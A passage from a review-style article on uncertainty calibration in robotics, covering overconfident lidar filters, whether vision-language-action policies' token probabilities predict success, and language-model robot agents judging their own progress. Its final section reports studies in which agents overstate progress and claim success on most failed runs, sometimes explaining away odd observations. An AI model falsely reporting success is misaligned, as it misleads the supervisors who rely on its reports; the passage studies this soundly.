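The calculation is right only if the points' errors are independent. But a small mistake in the sensor's calibration or timing shifts all the points in a scan together, and so does drift in the map. If this shared error has standard deviation τ and each point's own error has standard deviation σ, the average has variance

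τ² + σ²/n

and more points reduce only the second term. With a shared error of 6 cm, the standard deviation stays at 6 cm however many points the lidar collects. It is like measuring a table thousands of times with a tape measure that is missing its first 6 cm.

As with the robot in the corridor, the mismatch between scan and map moves the estimate but doesn't enter the covariance. Rønning and colleagues varied the noise setting and the number of points the filters used. The reported uncertainty changed with these settings, but the errors did not. In 22 of 23 combinations of filter and track, the NEES rose at about the rate expected if the errors had stayed the same.

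Using the results for Fast-LIO2, the team tried to fix the mismatch by adding a shared error for each scan to the filter's noise model. To make the reported uncertainty match the actual errors on this track, they had to assume that each scan was shifted by about 1.1 m, although the scans differed from the map by only about 4 mm. They conclude that the shared error builds up in the map, which the filters treat as exact. If the map is 6 cm out of place, a new scan can match it perfectly and still give a position that is 6 cm wrong. This explanation fits the evidence, but the team hasn't tested a filter that tracks the map's uncertainty.

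### Checking one estimator against another

A delivery robot on a real street has no ground truth for its position, but it can run two estimators and compare them. If their errors are independent, the variance of the difference between the two estimates is the sum of their variances. Rønning and colleagues therefore divide the squared difference by the sum of the two reported variances.

Suppose two estimators of a robot's position along a line always disagree by 2 cm. One reports a variance of 1 mm² and the other 4 mm². The squared difference divided by the sum of the variances is 400/5 = 80, while accurate reports would give a median of about 0.455. At least one of the estimators must be overconfident, though the test doesn't show which. If both had reported a standard deviation of 2 cm, the ratio would be 4/8 = 0.5, which is no cause for suspicion.

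The test can reveal overconfidence, but passing it doesn't show that the reported uncertainty is accurate. Two estimators that use the same faulty map may place the robot in the same wrong corridor, and subtracting one position from the other cancels the shared error.

The test also assumes that the two errors don't tend to go in opposite directions. If they did, the difference would be larger than the sum of the variances allows. The team checked this assumption against the reference positions and found that it failed on some tracks, where the result could have been inflated by a factor of at most 1.7.

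On the easier tracks, the comparison showed that at least one filter in each pair was overconfident by a factor of at least 180 to 330 in variance. The factors measured against the reference were mostly 10 to 100 times higher than that. The gap could come from errors that the filters share or from errors in the reference. Even so, the comparison could have warned an engineer, without any reference, that something was badly wrong.

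### Reports that follow the errors more closely

Some newer methods do better. Ćaran, Milić and colleagues (2026), in *Observability Analysis and Online Calibration of Visual-Inertial-Wheel Odometry for 4WIS4WID Mobile Robots*, built a filter for a robot that steers and drives each of its four wheels independently. The filter combines wheel, camera and inertial measurements, and estimates details such as the size of each wheel as the robot drives. They measured its NEES in 20 simulated runs, with a target of 6:

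| Starting values for the wheels | Filter keeps correcting them | Average NEES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Yes | 3.56 |
| Wrong | Yes | 3.72 |
| Accurate | No | 10.39 |
| Wrong | No | 170.75 |

With the corrections on, the filter was mildly underconfident, reporting standard deviations roughly 30% too large. The paper attributes this to a minimum noise level that the filter always assumes for its wheel measurements.

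The last row also shows why the choice of average matters. The filter failed completely in 5 of those 20 runs, but the median NEES was only 2.03, which would suggest underconfidence. The factors for the lidar filters are based on medians, so rare extreme errors can't explain them.

Ćaran and colleagues also tested a real robot. The corrections reduced its position error from 34 cm to 21 cm, but the paper doesn't compare these errors with the reported uncertainty, so the good NEES values are evidence only about a simulation.

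*MAC-I²* (Fei, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from real sensors. The method uses neural networks to predict how reliable each measurement is, instead of using fixed noise figures. The camera network estimates the uncertainty of each feature it matches between two images, and the method combines these estimates into a covariance for the camera's movement. The team trained this network only on synthetic images, then tested it on recordings from a small drone. When they grouped the estimates by predicted uncertainty, the average error in each group was close to the prediction.

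This check is demanding, because a filter that always reported the same uncertainty would fail it. But it only covers movement between consecutive camera frames, so it doesn't show whether a robot would report the right uncertainty about its position after driving for an hour, when small shared errors have had time to build up.

The network for the inertial measurements was overconfident on new recordings, even though Fei and colleagues trained it with a loss that has the same form as the logarithmic score, which rewards accurate reports. To fix this, they trained the network on four recordings and adjusted only its uncertainty estimates on two others. Those estimates then followed the errors closely on the remaining five. All eleven recordings came from the same drone dataset, so the result is weak evidence of how the network would do on a different machine.

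Using learned covariances for both the camera and inertial sensors also made the estimates more accurate. The average rotation error fell to 0.22°, from 0.36° when every measurement had the same fixed uncertainty. But using learned covariances for the inertial sensors alone more than doubled the velocity error, from 0.021 to 0.053 m/s. An estimator weights each sensor by its uncertainty relative to the others, so improving only one covariance can make the estimates worse.

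### Benchmarks that reward accuracy alone

Sansoni and Tosetti (2025), in *The SLAM Confidence Trap*, blame the way researchers evaluate these systems. Early SLAM filters kept a full covariance, and papers often drew it as ellipses on the map. Later methods found the whole trajectory that best fitted all the measurements, often weighting them roughly instead of using justified covariances. In 2012, two influential benchmarks made trajectory error the standard measure of success. They argue that researchers then rarely tested whether the errors matched the reported uncertainty. They want researchers to treat accurate, real-time uncertainty as a main measure of success.

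Part of their evidence for the historical shift is that the share of publications mentioning uncertainty or covariance fell after 2010, but such mentions are only a rough guide to what researchers tested. Benchmarks also can't be the whole cause, since Julier and Uhlmann found overconfident filters more than a decade before those two benchmarks appeared.

The lidar results support the narrower claim that measuring only accuracy can miss the problem. Three of the four filters had typical errors of less than 30 cm on the easier tracks, so nobody looking at those errors would have a reason to check the covariances. Fast-LIO2 was also more accurate than Point-LIO but had a worse logarithmic score (about 10,000 against 1,500). Point-LIO's better score may come partly from its noise setting, which was ten times as large.

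Sansoni and Tosetti also use the example of spoofing, in which an attacker sends false satellite signals to mislead a vehicle about its position. They argue that a system with excellent benchmark scores may be unable to detect this. But a covariance that is accurate in normal conditions wouldn't reveal the attack by itself, because the readings aren't used to calculate it. The system would also have to check whether the satellite position differed from its other sensors' estimates by more than the uncertainties would explain. Accurate covariances make that check more reliable, since an overconfident filter might reject the correct sensor.

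Benchmarks that score uncertainty would need to publish how accurate their own reference positions are. Suppose a robot's errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and it reports that. If the reference has independent errors of the same size, the differences between the robot's estimates and the reference have a variance of 2 cm², and the robot's average NEES is 2 per dimension instead of 1. The robot would look overconfident even though its report was right. Adding the reference's variance to the robot's reported variance before calculating the NEES would correct this.

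## Do a robot policy's action probabilities predict whether it will succeed?

The average of a robot policy's action probabilities is usually a poor predictor of whether the policy will succeed. In several tests, this average ranked successful runs above failed ones no better than chance. The probabilities contain some information about success, but using it to predict success requires records of past successes and failures.

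### From a camera image to one number

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) generate movements the way a language model generates text, by choosing one token after another from a fixed list. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a widely used open model of this kind, which controls a robot arm with seven tokens per step. According to *SCALE* (2026), three tokens set the hand's movement along x, y and z, three set its rotation (roll, pitch and yaw), and one sets the gripper. For each token, OpenVLA divides the usual range of movement into 256 equal bins and gives every bin a probability. The robot carries out the movement given by the most probable bin for each token.

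Suppose the chosen bins have these probabilities:

| x | y | z | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Gripper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Zollo and Zemel turn them into one confidence number by taking the mean:

c = (1/D) Σ max p⁽ᵈ⁾

where D is the number of tokens and max p⁽ᵈ⁾ is the probability of the chosen bin for token d. Here c is 0.88.

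The 0.88 is the mean of seven token probabilities, not the probability of any event. OpenVLA chooses each token based on the ones before it, so the probability it gives to the complete movement is the product of the seven numbers, 0.41. Neither figure is the probability that the arm will finish its task. Zollo and Zemel use the mean as a stand-in for the chance of success. Their reason, which they treat as a hypothesis to test, is that a policy should give its actions high probabilities in familiar situations, where it also succeeds more often.

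### What the probabilities measure

OpenVLA learned from 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations by predicting the next token of the demonstrator's action. If it assigns a movement a probability of 70%, this means at best that demonstrators would make that movement 70% of the time in the same situation. Even if the probability is perfectly calibrated to what demonstrators do, it can be a poor predictor of whether the robot will succeed.

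Harmless variation in the demonstrations lowers a policy's mean token probability. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that isn't holding anything while the arm moves. If demonstrators opened and closed it at random, a policy that imitates them will give each option a probability of about 0.5. If the other six tokens are at 0.95, the mean falls from 0.95 to 0.89, although the gripper's position makes no difference to the task. Dividing the range of movement into narrow bins has a similar effect. If the model splits its probability evenly over four neighbouring bins, the chosen one gets only 0.25, even though the four movements differ by about 1% of the range.

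The action probability can also stay high after a mistake. Suppose the arm closes its gripper beside a cup and lifts. In the demonstrations, the arm always moves towards the shelf after lifting, so the model may give that movement a probability of 97% even when the gripper is empty. *Tri-Info* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such "phantom grasps" and also cases in which the robot freezes and the spread of its actions collapses. The paper measures the spread of the model's internal representations of its recent actions, not its token probabilities, so this is only indirect evidence that a stuck robot would report high confidence.

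### Four models in simulation

Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. The Spatial suite varies where things are, the Object suite varies what to pick up, and the Goal suite varies what to do. The LIBERO-10 suite has longer tasks, such as putting two items in a basket. Each suite has 10 tasks with 50 starting positions per task, and they recorded the model's confidence before its first movement. The table gives each model's success rate, with its expected calibration error (ECE) in brackets.

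| Suite | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 83% (0.088) | 86% (0.113) | 97% (0.162) | 89% (0.099) |
| Object | 88% (0.060) | 94% (0.046) | 96% (0.082) | 96% (0.210) |
| Goal | 76% (0.151) | 85% (0.129) | 96% (0.116) | 88% (0.065) |
| LIBERO-10 | 53% (0.381) | 77% (0.175) | 93% (0.134) | 67% (0.184) |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, a higher success rate always goes with a lower ECE. This is partly because ECE can fall when the success rate moves closer to the model's average confidence, even if its reports become no more informative. For example, a model that reports 90% before every run has an ECE of 0.37 if it succeeds 53% of the time and zero if it succeeds 90% of the time. Zollo and Zemel checked this effect and found that it explains part of the trend, but not all of it.

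UniVLA and NORA don't follow the pattern, and they are sometimes underconfident. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the Spatial runs, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.028 of its ECE of 0.162, and the rest must be underconfidence. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the two models may differ because their tokens are compressed codes for whole movements rather than separate directions, but they haven't tested this.

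Calibration also depends on how the token probabilities are combined. Averaged over the four suites, UniVLA's ECE was 0.123 with the mean token probability, 0.049 with the highest and 0.336 with the lowest. For MolmoAct, the lowest probability worked best. The mean did best on average across the four models, but an engineer couldn't know in advance whether it would suit a new model.

Comparing the action probabilities with a constant guess is a harder test. In all 22 combinations of model and suite in the study, including those with compressed versions of OpenVLA, the Brier score was worse than that of always reporting the suite's success rate. The difference was tiny for OpenVLA on the Object tasks (0.108 against 0.106) but large on LIBERO-10 (0.398 against 0.249).

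This comparison is slightly unfair because only the constant guess uses the outcomes. However, Zollo and Zemel also replaced each run's confidence with the model's average confidence for that suite, which uses no outcomes, and most Brier scores changed little. So differences between runs in the model's confidence before the first movement did little to predict which runs would succeed.

### Halfway through a run

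The robot has more information once it starts moving. Zollo and Zemel measured the calibration of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version throughout the Spatial, Object and Goal tasks. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the run, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed runs was also generally largest around halfway. They attribute the later decline to cases like the empty gripper, in which the robot has already failed but the model still gives its next movement a high probability.

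However, they defined "halfway" in hindsight, as half of each run's final length. In LIBERO, a successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed run continues until the time limit. Halfway is therefore step 60 in a run that succeeds at step 120, but step 150 in a failed run with a 300-step limit. The failed run has had more time to go visibly wrong, so a supervisor watching live should expect a smaller gap.

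Averaging all the confidence values up to the current point in a run improved the Brier score as the run went on, because failed runs got lower values than successful ones. But it generally made the ECE worse, because the values for failed runs were still much too high.

Zollo and Zemel imagine a rule that stops the robot when it is close to an object and its confidence is in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task. In one run with a wine bottle, confidence dropped sharply before the robot knocked the bottle over, so the rule could have prevented the accident. In another run, confidence fell below the threshold during the grasp, but the robot still succeeded.

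### Twenty ways to ask for a bowl

A policy's confidence also depends on the instruction's wording. Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction in 20 ways, such as "lift" or "grasp" the black bowl instead of "pick up". The robot carried out the original instruction, but its reported confidence was its average confidence across the 20 rewordings.

| Model and suite | ECE, original wording | ECE, 20 wordings | Brier score, original | Brier score, 20 wordings |
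| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.105 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 | 0.116 | 0.207 | 0.197 |
| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

OpenVLA's ECE fell by between 24% and 40%, while the other models' ECE hardly changed. The Brier scores improved much less, so the method mostly corrected overall confidence and did little to distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

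The averaged confidence also partly reflects movements the robot doesn't make. OpenVLA's first movement under the original wording matched those under the alternative wordings on all six motion tokens in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite. The differences were usually small, though, and the gripper command matched more than 99% of the time.

### Can the probabilities pick out the failures?

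Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments*, measured how well OpenVLA's token entropy ranks failed runs above successful ones. They argue that averaging over a whole run can be misleading, because a successful run can include harmless stretches of high entropy, while a failed run may have low entropy except for a few seconds around the mistake. They therefore also averaged over windows of 70 steps, about 3.5 seconds, and kept only each run's highest average. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

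| Suite | Average over the run | Highest 70-step window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 | 0.699 |

The simple average predicts success well on the Spatial tasks but no better than chance on LIBERO-10, so a good result on one set of tasks is weak evidence that the method will work on another. The window results may somewhat overstate how well the method predicts failure, because failed runs in LIBERO last longer and contain more windows, which makes a high maximum more likely even if nothing else differs.

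Tang and colleagues also tested a version of the oscillation idea by giving more weight to entropy at steps where the commanded movement reversed direction. This raised the AUROC by 0.04 or less on every suite. They then let an optimizer choose the weights. On two suites it weighted reversals 19 times as heavily as steady movement, but on the other two it weighted them only one nineteenth as heavily. These weights don't support the paper's conclusion that oscillation is a strong sign of failure.

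Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested whether average action probabilities predict success on five combinations of policy and task set, two of them with real robot arms. The AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.49 in all five. When they trained a small network to predict success from the whole sequence of probabilities, its AUROC on unfamiliar tasks was between 0.70 and 0.83 in four cases and 0.57 in the fifth, which used a real arm.

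The training method adjusts each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the outcome. If the network gives a 60% chance of success at one step and 30% at the next, training pulls the 60% down. The large improvement over the average shows that the action probabilities help predict success. A network can learn, for example, that an uncertain gripper command matters during a grasp but not before it.

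### Platt scaling

A simpler way to use past outcomes is Platt scaling, which replaces a confidence c with

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

An engineer chooses α and β to minimize the negative log-likelihood on past runs. Suppose a robot succeeded in 80% of the runs where it reported 95% and 50% of the runs where it reported 85%. The best fit is then α = 13.86 and β = −11.78. A new report of 90% becomes 67%. A report of 70% becomes 11%, but that figure is a guess, because the engineer has no data in that range.

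Platt scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged when α is positive. If the original confidence can't separate successes from failures, Platt scaling will move every reported confidence close to the average success rate.

Zollo and Zemel found that the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between the tokens for different directions of movement. One likely reason is that gripper commands occur in nearly all demonstrations, while a large turn of the wrist is rare. A single curve fitted to the mean can't correct for this, so they fit a separate curve to each token and then average the results:

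c̃ = (1/D) Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(α_d p⁽ᵈ⁾ + β_d))

For example, suppose a robot has only two tokens, one for vertical movement and one for the gripper. Its past runs succeeded 90% of the time when the gripper token had a probability of 0.95, and 40% of the time when it had 0.75. The two cases were equally common, and the vertical token's probability made no difference to success. The gripper's curve gives a success rate of 90% or 40%, depending on the token's probability, while the vertical curve always gives 65%.

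| Vertical | Gripper | Mean | Actual success rate | Average of separate curves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 40% | 52.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 90% | 77.5% |

A single curve would give both runs the same report because their means are equal. Separate curves give them different reports, but these are still too close to 65% because the uninformative token gets half the weight.

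Zollo and Zemel fitted the curves on 20% of the runs and tested them on the rest. In some cases, separate curves lowered the ECE by almost 20% compared with a single curve. The method only works if each token stands for one direction. The VLA π0-FAST compresses several steps of movement into a variable number of tokens, so it has no separate gripper token to correct.

### VLAConf: measuring familiarity

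Other VLAs, such as π0.5, generate a continuous movement by gradually reshaping random noise, so they have no action tokens whose probabilities could be averaged. One can instead use the model's internal features, the numbers with which it represents the current scene and instruction. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason to expect this to work. On LIBERO-10, four measures taken from OpenVLA's token probabilities detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 0.49 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Comparing the model's internal features with those from successful runs gave 0.76 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new ones.

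Huang and colleagues designed VLAConf for policies with or without tokens. It measures how familiar a situation is from successful demonstrations. For each step of each demonstration, the team randomly generates 64 values of +1 or −1, then trains a small network to predict them from the VLA's features and the step number. Since the values are random, the network can do no better than predict their average across similar situations. The squared output is 1 for a situation that occurred once, but averages 1/100 for one that occurred 100 times, because the values mostly cancel. A large squared output therefore marks an unfamiliar situation.

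During a run, VLAConf keeps the highest score so far and uses Platt scaling, fitted on runs with known outcomes, to convert it into a chance of success. The method assumes that situations common in successful demonstrations tend to lead to success.

Huang and colleagues compared VLAConf with token probabilities and with Zollo and Zemel's rewording method on OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA:

| Method | ECE, before the run | ECE, halfway | Brier score, before the run | Brier score, halfway |
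| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.212 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.176 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.036 | 0.028 | 0.170 | 0.165 |
| VLAConf | 0.034 | 0.119 | 0.161 | 0.107 |

Always reporting each suite's success rate would give a Brier score of about 0.16 or 0.17, and VLAConf's score before the run is hardly better. By the halfway point its Brier score is much better, but its ECE has more than tripled. VLAConf is about 11 times faster than the rewording method, which has to run the VLA on every alternative instruction.

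On π0.5, VLAConf's closest competitor was logistic regression, a simple statistical model trained on the same features and on past outcomes. VLAConf's main advantage was in ranking failures, where it did much better (an AUROC of 0.876 against 0.731). The Brier scores were similar (0.068 and 0.072), and logistic regression had a slightly lower ECE.

Even this advantage may be partly due to timing. The π0.5 comparison defines "halfway" in hindsight, as Zollo and Zemel do, so VLAConf scores failed runs at later steps than successful ones. VLAConf also takes the step number as an input, and few successful demonstrations are still going at a late step. It could therefore score a failed run as unfamiliar just because the run has lasted longer.

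When Huang and colleagues removed the step number, the Brier score on π0.5 worsened from 0.067 to 0.088, about the score of a constant guess. They take this as evidence that a situation's meaning depends on the stage of the task (an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not after a lift). Both explanations fit the result, and comparing all runs at the same step would help to separate them.

The team also tested using VLAConf to decide when to call for help. In simulation, a stronger policy briefly took over from π0.5 in the 10% of runs with the lowest confidence, which raised the success rate from 88.7% to 94.7%. Helping in a similar number of runs chosen at random raised it to 89.7%. With help in 30% of runs, however, using VLAConf gave 92.0%, while handing over at a fixed time in 27% of runs gave 94.0%. The team used complete recordings of the same runs without help to choose which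 ones to help, so a live system might do worse.

In the tests on a real arm, VLAConf did no better than a constant guess:

| Task | Successes | Brier score, VLAConf | Brier score, always reporting the task's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

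The constant guess benefits from hindsight, and the differences are small given about 50 runs per task. But the paper reports no AUROC or competing method for the real arm, so these tests offer no evidence that VLAConf can distinguish successful runs from failed ones outside simulation.

### CalVLA: training the probabilities on outcomes

*CalVLA* changes the policy itself, so that its own token probabilities reflect success. The method takes pairs of moments from a successful and a failed run at the same task, at about the same fraction of each run's length. If c⁺ is the mean token probability in the successful run and c⁻ is the mean in the failed one, the penalty is

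[max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²

For example, if the successful run has a value of 0.90 and the other run has 0.85, the penalty is 0.0225. The penalty is zero once the successful run's value is at least 0.2 higher. Training on 11,378 such pairs adjusted a small set of weights added to OpenVLA.

The test used 100 new starting positions from LIBERO-10 and averaged the AUROC at steps 130 and 260. Comparing runs at the same step avoids the timing problem in the VLAConf results, although the comparison at step 260 includes only runs that are still going.

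| Method | AUROC | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original OpenVLA, lowest token probability | 0.449 | 58% |
| Linear model on OpenVLA's internal features | 0.644 | 58% |
| CalVLA, mean token probability | 0.739 | 55% |

CalVLA's AUROC was 0.733 with the lowest token probability, so its improvement over the original policy doesn't come from switching to the mean. CalVLA's lead of 0.096 over the linear model is less certain, because the 95% interval (−0.011 to 0.202) includes zero.

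The linear model also has the advantage of not changing the robot's behaviour, because it only reads OpenVLA's features. CalVLA's training can change which movement is most probable, and therefore what the robot does. Across three training runs, the adapted policy succeeded 58, 54 and 53 times out of 100. Any drop in success could be due to chance, but a warning signal that makes the robot fail more often would not be worth adding.

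*CalVLA* tests only ranking, in simulation, and nothing in its training encourages calibration. The training penalty is zero for the pair of confidences 0.9 and 0.7 and for the pair 0.4 and 0.2, so a reported confidence of 0.9 from the adapted policy doesn't mean a 90% chance of success. To give a supervisor a probability of success, an engineer would still have to fit a Platt curve to the adapted policy's own runs.

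## Can robots run by language models judge their own progress?

Robots run by language models can judge their own progress, but not reliably. In simulated homes, they often report more progress than they have made, and with more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Their confidence still tends to be higher when they are right than when they are wrong.

A general-purpose language model that accepts images can control a robot by choosing actions from a list. It receives a camera image and a written task, and replies with an action such as "pick up the cup". Separate software moves the robot, and the model then receives a new image. Because the model also writes ordinary text, a person can ask it at every step how the task is going.

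Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, did this with eight models, giving each the same 100 tasks in a simulator. The tasks ranged from simple gestures to jobs with several goals in a fixed order. In each round, the model gets one image from the robot's viewpoint and a text description of the robot's posture, what it is holding and the objects in view. It also gets a record of its own earlier actions and reports. Before choosing one of 42 actions, it answers these questions and gives its confidence in each answer:

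- Which of the task's requirements has the robot met so far?
- Did the last action bring progress, no change or a step backwards?
- Which requirements will the robot have met by the end?

The model also makes a forecast before the first action and judges the result after the last one. An answer about which requirements have been met counts as correct only if the whole list is correct, so a robot that has met two requirements but reports three gets no credit. The correct answers come from the simulator's records, which the model cannot see. If the task is to put a key on a table, picking up the key is progress, and dropping it on the way reverses that progress.

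The simulator also disrupts some actions, with 17 types of disturbance. For example, a door may fail to open, or the robot may stop short of its destination or drop what it is holding. The simulator gives no error message, so the model has to detect the disturbance from the next image or description. Runs had 0.92 disturbances on average, and about half had none.

### Overestimates late in the run

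All eight models overestimated their progress more in the later part of a run than at the start. Their later estimates were 10.6 to 22.0 percentage points too high, depending on the model. With an error of that size, a model that had met half of the requirements would report that it had met 61% to 72% of them.

Yang and colleagues suggest that progress becomes harder to judge as a run goes on. At first the robot has achieved nothing, so "nothing yet" is usually the right answer. Later, the model has to check whether its latest action worked and whether its earlier achievements still hold. The models' confidence didn't fall enough to reflect this added difficulty. Gemini 3.8 Flash's average confidence in its progress reports stayed between 96.2% and 96.9% throughout. The other seven models' confidence fell, but by less than their accuracy.

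The forecasts became more accurate as the run went on. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would complete almost everything, and they later lowered their predictions. But their estimates still tended to be too high after the last action, when the result was already fixed.

A model's rank in its maker's lineup did not reliably predict how accurately it judged its own progress. GPT-6.1 Terra judged its progress more accurately than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude Haiku 5.5 did so more accurately than Claude Sonnet 5.5. In both pairs, the model that judged itself more accurately also completed more tasks.

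### The eggplant and the mop

In one run, the task was to wash the robot's face and then eat bread. The robot picked up an eggplant, and the model reported progress with 99% confidence. The robot then ate the eggplant, but the model inferred that the robot had eaten the bread and reported progress again, with 96% confidence. Neither action brought the robot closer to finishing the task. None of the 17 disturbances swaps one object for another, so none of them caused this mistake.

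Another task was to clean a stain with a mop and then sit down. The model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, picked up the mop and correctly reported progress with 99% confidence. A disturbance then made the robot drop the mop. The model reported that mopping had failed and that the robot was not yet seated, and it answered "no change", again with 99% confidence. Since it had counted picking up the mop as progress, it should have counted dropping it as a step backwards. "No change" would be defensible if only the final goals counted, because the floor was as dirty as before.

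These two cases show the most common kinds of error, which are reporting progress when nothing has changed and failing to notice a step backwards. The reasons for false progress reports varied by model. GPT-6 Luna had acted on the wrong object in 71% of its false reports, and DeepSeek in 67%. In 54% of Terra's, it had acted on the right object but hadn't met the task's conditions, such as the required distance. GPT-6.1 Sol sorted the errors into these categories, including its own, so the percentages are approximate.

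False progress reports also coincided with worse forecasts. When a model reported progress that had not happened and changed its forecast at the same time, its predicted completion rose by an average of 30.6 percentage points, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.3 points. When the forecast stayed the same, confidence in it rose on average after both true and false reports, but less after false ones.

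Yang and colleagues interpret this as small errors spreading to the larger forecast. That is plausible, but the model writes both answers in the same round, so one misread image could cause both errors. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by inserting a false progress report into the written history and checking whether the next forecast rises.

### A near-perfect ECE with almost no information

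The table shows how well the models' confidence in the forecasts they made before the first action matched the results. Yang and colleagues also recalibrated these confidence levels with a version of Platt scaling, which they fitted on some tasks and tested on others.

| Model | ECE | ECE after recalibration | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 14% | 8% | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 13% | 0.76 |
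| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34% | 9% | 0.80 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 34% | 8% | 0.77 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35% | 8% | 0.87 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 40% | 10% | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49% | 7% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 13% | 0.81 |

Terra was the best calibrated model (lowest ECE) but the second worst at ranking its forecasts (AUROC). DeepSeek was the worst calibrated and the second best at ranking. The recalibrated values are too close to rank the models, because with only about 100 forecasts per model, chance could produce gaps of several percentage points.

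Across all types of judgment, the AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.93. The highest value was for Terra's reports of current progress, and the lowest was for Gemini's reports of what the last action had changed. Yet recalibration gave those Gemini reports the lowest ECE in the study:

| Reports of the last change | ECE | ECE after recalibration | AUROC, all runs | AUROC within a run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
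| Terra | 5.56% | 2.29% | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Gemini | 20.39% | 0.03% | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Recalibration moved all of Gemini's confidence values into a single bin, so the ECE compared only the average confidence with the overall accuracy, which were almost equal. Like the delivery robot that reports 66% before every trip, the recalibrated Gemini gives a supervisor no way to tell which reports to doubt. Terra's reports are far more useful for this, even though their recalibrated ECE is about 75 times as high.

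### Do stronger models do better?

*EmbodiedMonitor* tested mostly the smaller models of several families and left out GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Its simulator lacks the sensor noise and continuous movement of a real robot, and the models saw one still image per step instead of video. Better models or richer input might reduce the errors.

Stronger models still make similar mistakes. *LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models, including Astra and Opus 5.5, control a simulated arm in tasks with hidden traps. In two tasks where failure is hard to see, the agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts. One of these tasks was to put cubes in a box with a transparent lid. Opus 5.5 noticed that the gripper kept stopping early, but mistook the lid for the bottom of the box and let go. It then reported that the cubes were "all resting flat and verified".

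In 69% of the false claims by Astra and Opus 5.5, the model's written reasoning included an odd observation and then explained it away. Reminding Opus 5.5 to check every goal raised its success rate only from 0% to 13%, while telling it the hidden cause raised the rate to 88%. Opus 5.5 could usually carry out the task when given the cause, so its main problem was interpreting the odd observations.

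*RUIBench* (2026), *ICLWorld* (2026) and *CodeActionBench* (2026) also count how often failed robot runs end with a claim of success.

| Test | Agent | Failed runs that ended in a success claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *RUIBench* | Claude Code | 82% |
| *RUIBench* | Codex | 71% |
| *ICLWorld* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% |
| *ICLWorld* | GPT-6 Astra | 24% |
| *CodeActionBench* | Two Claude Opus systems | 34% and 27% |
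| *CodeActionBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 15% |

Astra made fewer false claims than the Opus models in both tests that compared them. In the last test, many of the failed runs stopped without a claim, so the Opus models' false-claim rates would probably be higher if every run had ended with one. The rates depend heavily on the task, so a supervisor can't apply a figure from one test to a different job.

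Poor eyesight doesn't fully explain the false claims. In *RUIBench*, a separate judge saw only the final images that the agent had already received, and it recognized 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. For Codex, the judge was the same model in a fresh conversation. (A judge that rejected everything would catch every false claim, so these figures are impressive only if it rarely rejects real successes.)

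A model may also sometimes claim success just to end the run. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found false success reports even in runs where the agent had made no progress. The model may have misjudged the situation, or it may use the report as its default way to stop, and its behaviour alone can't show which.

### Asking in a different way

How a model is asked about its confidence affects its answer. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of asking, using three models that are now old and 30 tasks in the video game Minecraft, from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond. The simplest asks the model directly how confident it is. Others ask it to reason step by step, to make a plan first, or to list several possible answers with a probability for each.

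| Model | ECE, asked directly | ECE, best method | AUROC, asked directly | AUROC, best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4V | 27% | 15% | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| STEVE | 43% | 26% | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| MineLLM | 49% | 34% | 0.53 | 0.64 |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best AUROC for all three models. But choosing the best of five methods after seeing the results exaggerates the improvement somewhat, and 30 tasks is a small sample for measuring ECE.

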